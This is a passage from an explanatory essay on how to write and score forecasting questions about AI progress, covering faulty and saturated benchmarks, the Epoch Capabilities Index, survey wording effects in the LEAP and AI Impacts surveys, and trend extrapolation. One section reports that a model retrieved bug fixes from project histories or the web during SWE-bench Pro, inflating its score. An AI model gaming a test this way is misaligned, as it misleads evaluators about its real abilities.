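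The errors had also put a limit on scores. If the old version rejected correct solutions to a third of the problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. LEAP's panellists made their first forecasts for 2028 and 2031 in 2025, when nobody knew about this limit. Someone who forecast 90% for 2031 may have been right about AI's mathematical ability, even though that score was impossible on the old version.

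Software benchmarks had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix bugs in real open-source software and runs tests to check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

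### Models that have seen the answers

Some flaws raise scores instead of lowering them. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public software projects, because the original fixes are also public.

A model with internet access can also look up the fix during the test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, Cursor found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, which would have changed the answer to a question with a threshold of 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly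 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from project histories.

Keeping the problems private helps, but somebody usually has access. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks whether this gave OpenAI's model an advantage by comparing its scores on the material OpenAI had with its scores on what Epoch held back. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch held back. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so there is no sign that access helped. But Epoch held back only 20 Tier 4 problems, and a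 comparison that small could easily miss a moderate advantage.

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing any answers, for example by training it on many similar problems. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, benchmark scores understate how far these models lag behind the leading private ones, and forecasting questions that use those scores to measure the gap would have the same bias.

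### When the scores run out

Even a benchmark without errors stops being useful once models solve nearly everything in it. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of 41 problems, not counting two that are public. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

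When a benchmark is close to saturated, its scores reveal little about how wrong a forecast was. Suppose one forecaster expected AI to be just about good enough for Tier 4 and gave a median of 90%, while another expected AI to be far beyond this test and gave 99%. If the best score is 97%, their medians miss by seven and two points, and receive penalties of 3.5 and 1 under LEAP's rule. On a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 80%, both would have said "almost certainly" and received nearly the same Brier score. Yet they disagreed about whether AI could solve much harder mathematics than Tier 4's, and a score of 97% doesn't show which of them was right. Even the gap between 97% and 99% may be meaningless, because one faulty problem among 41 moves the score by 2.4 points.

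The ceiling also favours people who underestimated progress. Someone who forecast 90% can't be more than ten points too low, however capable AI becomes, but could have been up to 90 points too high. Asking when the best score will first pass a middling level, such as 50%, partly fixes this. Forecasters who answered 2028 and 2032 for Tier 4 would both have been too late, and we could still see by how much.

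Time horizons have no maximum, but METR can run out of tasks long enough to measure them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. One of its intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Until METR has longer tasks, its data will rarely show whether a forecast of 20 hours or 100 hours was closer.

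### Naming a version, a harness or a successor

The simplest way to guard against changes is to name one version of the benchmark and ignore later ones. This keeps the question's meaning fixed but leaves that version's errors in place, so a question tied to the first version of FrontierMath would still count wrong answers as right. The organisation that runs the benchmark also has little reason to keep testing new models on a version it has replaced.

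A benchmark can also change within a single version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows several changes before the big correction. In November 2025, Epoch allowed models ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per problem because they kept running out, but it reran only some recent models. In January 2026, it fixed two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores, which gave GPT-5.2 Pro two more correct answers out of 48, or about four percentage points. Connection failures could affect scores as much. Epoch had to mark three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 answers wrong after repeated failures.

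Naming a harness makes results comparable, but the writer has to choose between two reasonable options. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve its games in the Standard harness, which also allows fair comparisons between companies. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it, closer to what a paying customer gets. The Standard harness seems better for questions about progress over several years, because older models already have scores in it, but it may greatly understate what AI will be able to do by a given date.

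A successor clause specifies which benchmark will replace the original if it becomes unusable. For a question about SWE-bench, a clause that followed OpenAI's recommendation in February would have moved the question to a benchmark that OpenAI rejected by July. The replacement may also be far harder than the original. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. If a question about scoring 80% on Tier 4 had moved to this benchmark with the same threshold, a near-certain "yes" would have become very uncertain.

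The Erdős benchmark avoids some of the earlier problems. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so the benchmark doesn't need an answer key that could contain errors. Each model has one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. When the benchmark started, there were no solutions for models to train on. That protection weakens as people publish solutions, and Epoch AI counted 17 solved problems by 29 October 2026, including any that people solved without AI. The training data of every model it had tested by then ended before the first of these solutions. A bigger difficulty for forecasters is that nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are, and some may stay unsolved for decades.

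### An index without a maximum

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so the scale can outlast any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the basic method, which resembles how examiners compare students who sat different exams. If one model took tests A and B, and another took tests B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare A with C.

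Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steeper benchmark is better at separating similar models, but it saturates sooner.

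Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval.

The formula also shows that large gains in capability barely raise the score near a benchmark's ceiling. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a score of 90% corresponds to an ECI of about 156, 97% to about 162, and 99.9% to about 178. The rise from 97% to 99.9% therefore takes about 16 ECI points, nearly as many as separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

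The index's main weakness for forecasters is that its past values can change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new models and new results can shift a model's estimate even if its scores are unchanged, and that Epoch may revisit the two fixed points. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 167 in early September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives 166 on 16 September. That one-point difference is well within the uncertainty, but it could decide a question with a threshold of 167.

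On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has revised its method. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the resolver may adjust them as they see fit to keep them comparable. This has the same drawback as a resolution council, since traders must also predict the resolver's judgment. A stricter rule would use the first score Epoch publishes for each model. It would be easy to apply but would ignore later corrections, including good ones.

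The difficulty of the benchmarks also limits the index in practice, even though it has no set maximum. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, lie between 10% and 90%, and it treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. If a future model scored above 90% on almost every benchmark, Epoch would have to add harder ones before it could place the model on the scale. The index is also affected by tuning and by training on test material, and a single number hides differences between fields. Astra led the general index at 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable led Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

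### Measuring what people do with AI

Question writers can also ask about AI's effects in the world instead of benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The share of preprints that acknowledge AI is closer to what most people want to know than a score on Tier 4, and no laboratory can raise it by choosing a better harness. But it depends on what authors choose to disclose. If journals started to require a statement about AI, the share could double in a month even if mathematicians didn't change how they work.

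Measures like this are also slower and noisier than benchmarks, so they're a poor choice for a question that closes in three months. They are probably the better choice for a question with a 2031 deadline, since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

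## How much do wording and answer format change the forecasts?

Even if a benchmark never changes, a forecast depends on the question's wording and answer format. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people different versions of a question. The groups should have the same beliefs on average, so a large gap between their answers comes from the difference between the versions.

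### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues describe its 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents, chosen at random, forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The others forecast "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions are about what is feasible, whether or not employers use the machines.

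| Survey year | Respondents in total | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet it was forecast to come at least 69 years later in all three surveys. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the two groups' forecasts can't both be right if the respondents understood the definitions as written.

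The two versions differed by more than one word, so that word may not explain the whole 69-year gap between the forecasts. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first worked through several specific jobs, which may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

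### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also randomly varied the answer format. Some respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. In principle, the two formats are interchangeable.

People imply later dates when they give probabilities for fixed years than when they give years for fixed probabilities. Katja Grace, the surveys' lead author, gave an example from 2016. Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

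Nobody knows which format is more accurate, because most of the important forecasts in these surveys are for dates decades away. Grace and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves from both formats. This is a reasonable compromise, but the combined date still depends on how many people answered in each format, and it would probably have been later if everyone had given probabilities for fixed years.

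### Very small probabilities

Answer format has its largest effect when people estimate tiny risks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) cites a survey that the institute published in 2023. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

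Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those feel like the smallest sensible percentages. The "1 in X" format makes smaller numbers easier to express, but its examples may also pull answers towards the probability of a lightning strike. The survey therefore shows that at least one format gives badly misleading answers, but it doesn't show which.

Scoring wouldn't help much either, since the Brier scores for the two estimates differ by only 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen.

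Connacher Murphy of the Forecasting Research Institute replied to Bouchard that this is a problem with measuring low probabilities, and that she shouldn't confuse it with the effects of phrasing in general. He has a point, because a factor of 750,000 is possible only near zero, and nobody should expect an error of that size in an answer such as 23%. But the AI Impacts surveys show that large effects also occur when the probabilities aren't tiny.

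### Asking what other people will say

Some questions have no fact that will settle them. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether AI progress since 2025 was rapid, even if they agree on every benchmark score. Designers therefore can't score a forecaster's probability of rapid progress in the usual way, but they can ask for a metaprediction, a forecast of how a panel will later answer the question.

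The panel can only vote when the question comes due, which may be decades away. Reciprocal scoring avoids this wait by asking people to predict other forecasters' current predictions. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock propose rewarding forecasters for coming close to the median of a separate group of skilled forecasters. Two groups could estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100, and the organisers could score both as soon as they had answered.

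If the other forecasters are competent and trying hard, and nobody can talk to them, the best way to predict their median may be to work out the true probability carefully rather than guess popular opinion. The method assumes that no other number stands out as the answer everyone will expect the others to give. If everyone has just read a newspaper article that gives a 10% risk, they can all do well by answering 10%.

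Reciprocal scoring also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing important that the others don't. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished results and believes an event has a 40% chance, but expects the other group to say 10%. Reciprocal scoring rewards the engineer for answering 10%, so the forecast leaves out the most useful information. A later vote reduces this problem because the panel may have learned what the engineer knew by then, but the engineer still has to predict the panel's mistakes.

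LEAP still uses metapredictions. In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional at most of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability was 80%. Assuming the panellists do reach that agreement, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

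The median year of 2050 can easily mislead because it assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057. The format of the question therefore shifts the median by about seven years, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

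### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's most disputed metaprediction appeared in its first survey. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The full text took up more than three pages, and these are some of the details:

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Automated labs that make rapid advances in areas such as solar cells | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
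| Freelance software work | About half of jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

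The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if AI can match a human professional in 2025 on it at about the same cost and reliability. LEAP then asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

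LEAP's November 2025 report presented these numbers differently. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. In a footnote, they wrote that panellists had given "the probability LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, dropped the closest-match wording and reported a 23% chance of a rapid scenario.

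Bouchard first objected to that last omission. "Closest to rapid" includes outcomes that fall well short of the rapid scenario, as long as they are nearer to it than to the moderate one. The scenario as described must therefore be less likely to occur than to be the closest match. Murphy accepted this and promised to revise the report.

Her second objection was that the answers weren't probabilities. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" hasn't said how likely rapid progress is.

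### What an answer of 23% could mean

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, worked through this objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Imagine a panellist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the panellist thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If progress isn't rapid, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will choose it. The probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then

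0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361

This panellist should answer 36%, even though they think the probability of rapid progress is 23%. Even if the panel weren't biased towards "rapid", and had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, the answer would be 28%, which is still above 23%. When people think an event is unlikely, they should expect the panel to have many more chances to declare it wrongly than to miss it.

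LEAP's question was about the share of panellists, so titotal also supposed a panel of 57 people. The imaginary panellist expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. The best single answer now depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which LEAP uses, it is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people, or 37% of the panel

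Under absolute error, the best answer is the median outcome, which is 13 people, or 23%. (The post gives 35% and 20%, but its starting numbers lead to 37% and 23%.) The 23% matches the panellist's probability of rapid progress only by coincidence. The best answer would be 13 people for any probability below 50%, and 49 people for any probability above it.

Bouchard illustrated the same difficulty with the example of a volcano. If somebody asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted, the true answer will be close to either 0% or 100%. She thought that a person who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is right under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the person's own probability. So the institute's original reading of the answers can be correct, but only if panellists expect near-unanimous votes and know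 how to answer under squared error.

The calculation also works backwards. Under squared error, a panellist's belief in rapid progress is

belief = (answer − share if not rapid) ÷ (share if rapid − share if not rapid)

For an answer of 23%, this gives very different beliefs depending on what the panellist expects of the panel:

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Belief in rapid progress |
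|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 86% (titotal's 49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | About 0% |

LEAP didn't ask for the expected shares, so nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from their answers. Few panellists probably did this arithmetic anyway. titotal suspects that many of them gave their own probability of rapid progress, especially as the survey didn't repeat the question after the long descriptions. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread the question as being about the chance that each scenario would win the most votes.

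### The institute's defence and correction

The institute asked people to predict the panel's votes rather than just state their own beliefs, because it wants to measure accuracy and there may be no agreed answer in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that a group's judgment is more trustworthy than an individual's. A stubborn panellist, whom he called Bob, might say "rapid" in 2030 whatever happened. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' votes still yields useful information, and researchers can reward him for accuracy.

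titotal thought this was reasonable but replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. It might also come from someone who thinks the panellists will answer at random.

Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism didn't undermine the report as a whole, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general. Readers who wanted one number for how fast experts expected AI to advance would naturally have used the one from this question.

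By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the new wording in a blog post that month, so the correction reached at least some readers. The correction makes the description accurate, but it can't show which question the panellists thought they were answering.

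*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios in a later survey and describes the answers as each person's probability that the world will end up in each scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, economists on average gave a 14% chance that progress would "most closely match" the rapid scenario. LEAP's announcement left out that qualification. But the instructions also told respondents to consider how much experts might disagree about a given level of AI, so some of the earlier ambiguity may remain. The survey also showed respondents the average answers from LEAP's panel, which may have anchored their forecasts.

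The experts' median for rapid progress in that survey was 10%, compared with 20% in LEAP's first survey. But when LEAP's own panel answered a shortened version of the later survey in February 2026, its experts' median was again 20%. The lower figure could therefore come from differences between the two groups of experts, or in when they answered, rather than from the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, the institute would have to give different versions to random halves of the same panel, as AI Impacts did.

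### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard's third objection would apply even if LEAP had asked directly for probabilities. She thought the slow scenario already described something close to AGI, and put the chance of AI having those abilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. Panellists could not choose a scenario with little or no progress. Calling such an ambitious scenario "slow" might have led them to treat it as the least that could reasonably happen, and to expect more from AI than they otherwise would.

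Her best evidence concerned household robots. Metaculus's median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected such robots in about 2035. But the slow scenario describes less capable robots, which work only in some homes, need a consistent environment, and sometimes need human guidance. Panellists also only had to choose the closest match, so a world without even these robots could still count as "slow".

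Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought AI could already do most of what the slow scenario describes, or close to it, in 2025. Murphy said some people believed the scenario had already come true. At least the software part no longer looks ambitious. It requires AI to do about half of the freelance jobs that take 8 hours, and METR's usual scoring gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. METR doesn't consider that estimate robust, and real freelance jobs may be messier than its test tasks. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with odds of less than one in a thousand for the whole scenario, unless the robots make it that unlikely.

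The label may still have affected the forecasts. Panellists gave "slow" only 28%, and Tereick argued that they would have given it more if they had found it ambitious. Bouchard replied that if they had given it 95%, Tereick could have said they had seen through the label. She was right that a single version of the question can't show whether the label had an effect. In their report, Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as a plateau near current abilities with few improvements, so people who read only the summary would have pictured a less capable AI than the panellists did.

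Murphy defended the choice of three scenarios as a compromise, saying that more options would lengthen the survey and could lower the quality of the answers. But a fourth option for little progress would have added only a few lines, and giving it to half the panel would have shown whether leaving it out changed the answers.

### titotal's replacement questions

titotal proposed replacing LEAP's question with three:

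- A: How likely is it that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid?
- B: How likely is each scenario to be the panel's most common choice?
- C: If progress really is rapid, in your own view, what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? (The same question would follow for the other scenarios.)

These questions would distinguish the two people who both answered 50%. The one who trusts the panel might answer 50% to A, 50% to B and 100% to C. The one who expects random votes might answer 10% to A and 50% to both B and C. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI resembles B because it asks for the probability of a majority vote, but it has no equivalent of A.

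titotal says that B and C could both be scored. This is clearly true of B, but C depends on whether progress "really is" rapid, which is the judgment that no outside fact can settle. The institute would have to ask each forecaster again in 2030 and score only those who thought the condition had been met. That would give forecasters a way to avoid a bad score, by deciding that progress hadn't been rapid after all. Three questions about three scenarios would also require nine numbers instead of three. If that is too much, titotal would drop B or C and keep A, the one question that nobody can score.

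## When does a question only ask whether a trend will continue?

A trend-extrapolation question is one whose best available answer comes almost entirely from extending a known data series. An example is what 50% time horizon METR will report in a year's time. LEAP's panellists usually have a data series for a question about a benchmark, and the quickest way to make a respectable forecast is to plot the past scores and extend the line. They had no series to consult when they judged how rapid AI progress would be. Whether a company will shelve a finished model is a different kind of question, because there is no series to extend.

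### Replacing the forecaster with a rule

We can test whether a question only asks if a trend will continue by comparing a simple rule (a naive baseline) with the best forecasters available. If the rule is nearly as accurate, answering the question takes little more than extrapolating the trend.

Once a group of questions has resolved, the skill score measures how much smaller the forecasters' error is than a baseline's, as a share of the baseline's error. Suppose good forecasters miss the best scores on 50 benchmarks by 6 percentage points on average, while predicting "no change" misses by 20 points and predicting that the recent trend continues misses by 6.5. The forecasters' skill is 70% against "no change" but only 8% against the trend, so nearly everything useful they knew was already in the past scores.

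For yes-or-no questions, we can estimate how much accuracy we would lose by using the rule instead of a forecaster before the questions resolve. If the forecaster's probability p is right and the rule gives b, using the rule adds (p − b)² to the expected Brier score, which follows from the algebra that shows the score is proper. Suppose the rule gives 80%. If the forecaster says 90% and is right, using the rule adds only 0.01. If she says 30% because she has reason to expect a break in the trend, and she is right, it adds 0.25, which is the Brier score of someone who always answers 50%. A benchmark question therefore asks more than whether a trend will continue when a well-informed person has grounds to disagree with the extrapolation.

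Whoever runs the test must fix the rule in advance, including how many years of data it uses, because it's nearly always possible to find a line that fits afterwards. A small loss may mean that the forecasters were poor, rather than that there was nothing more to know. It also doesn't imply small errors. For example, nobody can beat a rule of always forecasting 50% on coin tosses, but that rule still has a Brier score of 0.25.

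### Straight lines and S-curves

Forecasters mostly use two kinds of curve. The first is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting value, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. The formula suits quantities that grow by a roughly constant percentage, such as time horizons or the computing power used for training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. Because time horizons grow in roughly this way, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before looking for changes in pace.

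Extending the straight line means assuming that whatever drives the growth will keep the percentage growth rate constant, and that there is no ceiling. For computing power this can't hold forever, because somebody has to pay for each doubling. The assumption may be harmless for a one-year forecast but bad for a ten-year forecast.

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-curve to them:

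score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(at + b)))

In this formula, t is the date, a sets how steep the curve is, and b sets when it passes 50%. Epoch AI uses the same curve for its index, but with a model's capability in place of the date. If the best score takes a year to rise from 20% to 50%, the curve gives 80% a year later and 94% a year after that. A straight line through the first two scores would give 110% by then.

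Fitting an S-curve requires assuming a steady underlying pace, a symmetrical shape, and a known ceiling. Sometimes the ceiling is a guess. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts, has no natural maximum, so Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, based on estimates by the benchmark's creators. It is also hard to extrapolate from early scores. When the best scores so far are 2%, 3% and 5%, many different S-curves fit them about equally well but can differ by years in when they reach 50%.

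### Three forecasts from one METR table

Even someone who has settled on a straight line must decide how far back to start it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It also gives three doubling times, which differ in the period of data that METR used. Extending each of them for one year from 320 minutes gives:

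| Models used for the line | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

For the middle row, the calculation is 320 × 2^(365/131), or about 2,200 minutes.

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest only because they use different fitting windows. Each window is defensible, since a longer one averages out more noise but can mislead if the pace has changed, while a shorter one adapts sooner but relies on few models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's original report had already mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported that faster pace, so a cautious forecaster had good reason to keep the longer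 window.

The forecast depends almost as much on the starting value. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and with a doubling time of 131 days, those two values give forecasts of 20 and 84 hours. Changes to the test also affect the forecast. In the January update, METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228, removing some and revising others. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because METR's estimates for older models went down while those for recent ones went up. With the earlier doubling time, the middle forecast would have been 25 hours instead of 37.

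"The recent trend continues" can therefore describe several baselines, depending on the window, and a comparison with it means little unless the window is stated. In this case the outcome may not show which window was best, because all three forecasts are above 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements beyond that length unreliable with its current tasks.

### A trend that changed pace

A reasonable extrapolation can miss by a lot, as it would have on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. Someone who extended the earlier pace from there would have forecast 148 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 167, and the 19-point gap is more than two years of progress at the old pace.

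The forecast could have been worse. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126. A line from there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only 3 points a year. By contrast, a forecaster who started again in August 2025, with a line from o1-mini to GPT-5, would have been almost exactly right:

| Date of forecast | Source of the pace | Points a year | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
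| June 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 137 | 30 too low |
| June 2024 | Epoch's pace before April 2024 | 8 | 148 | 19 too low |
| August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 15 | 166 | 1 too low |

The three forecasts are reconstructions that nobody could have made at the time, because Epoch AI hadn't yet introduced the index. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier pace of 8 points is only approximate.

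The date of the change is uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places it in April 2024 for the index and in October 2024 for METR's time horizons. A post called *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits two joined straight lines to METR's data and gets February or March 2024. Both series show a change in 2024, but this is weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks. Both depend on which tests people chose to write and run, so a change in the tests could make progress appear to speed up in both.

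The cause is also unclear. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In a later analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, months after the faster trend began, and that several models without this kind of reasoning already fit the faster trend.

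### How formal extrapolations have done

A single example chosen with hindsight can make extrapolation look much better or worse than it is. Researchers can judge it more fairly by applying one method to many models and testing it on data they didn't use for the fit.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) relates training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, the overall score was predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. One likely reason is that a model may go quickly from failing a task to solving it, but these jumps happen at different times for different tasks, so the average rises smoothly. A question about a benchmark's average is therefore more likely to be a trend-extrapolation question than one about a particular problem in it.

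Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Some use an S-curve to predict the score directly from the release date or training compute. The others use a straight line to forecast a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. One such measure is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. Another is the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

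They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and used it to forecast the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and forecast the third, and so on. These were the typical errors on six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
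| Through summary of other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The release date predicted better than compute in both of the indirect methods. Time itself doesn't improve a model, so the date probably works because it tracks several things that improved together, including compute and training methods. If those stopped improving together, the date would be a poor guide, and the forecaster couldn't tell this from the fit. The errors also cover short periods, some of only two months, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be several years ahead. An error of 8 points over two months may not beat a forecast of "no change".

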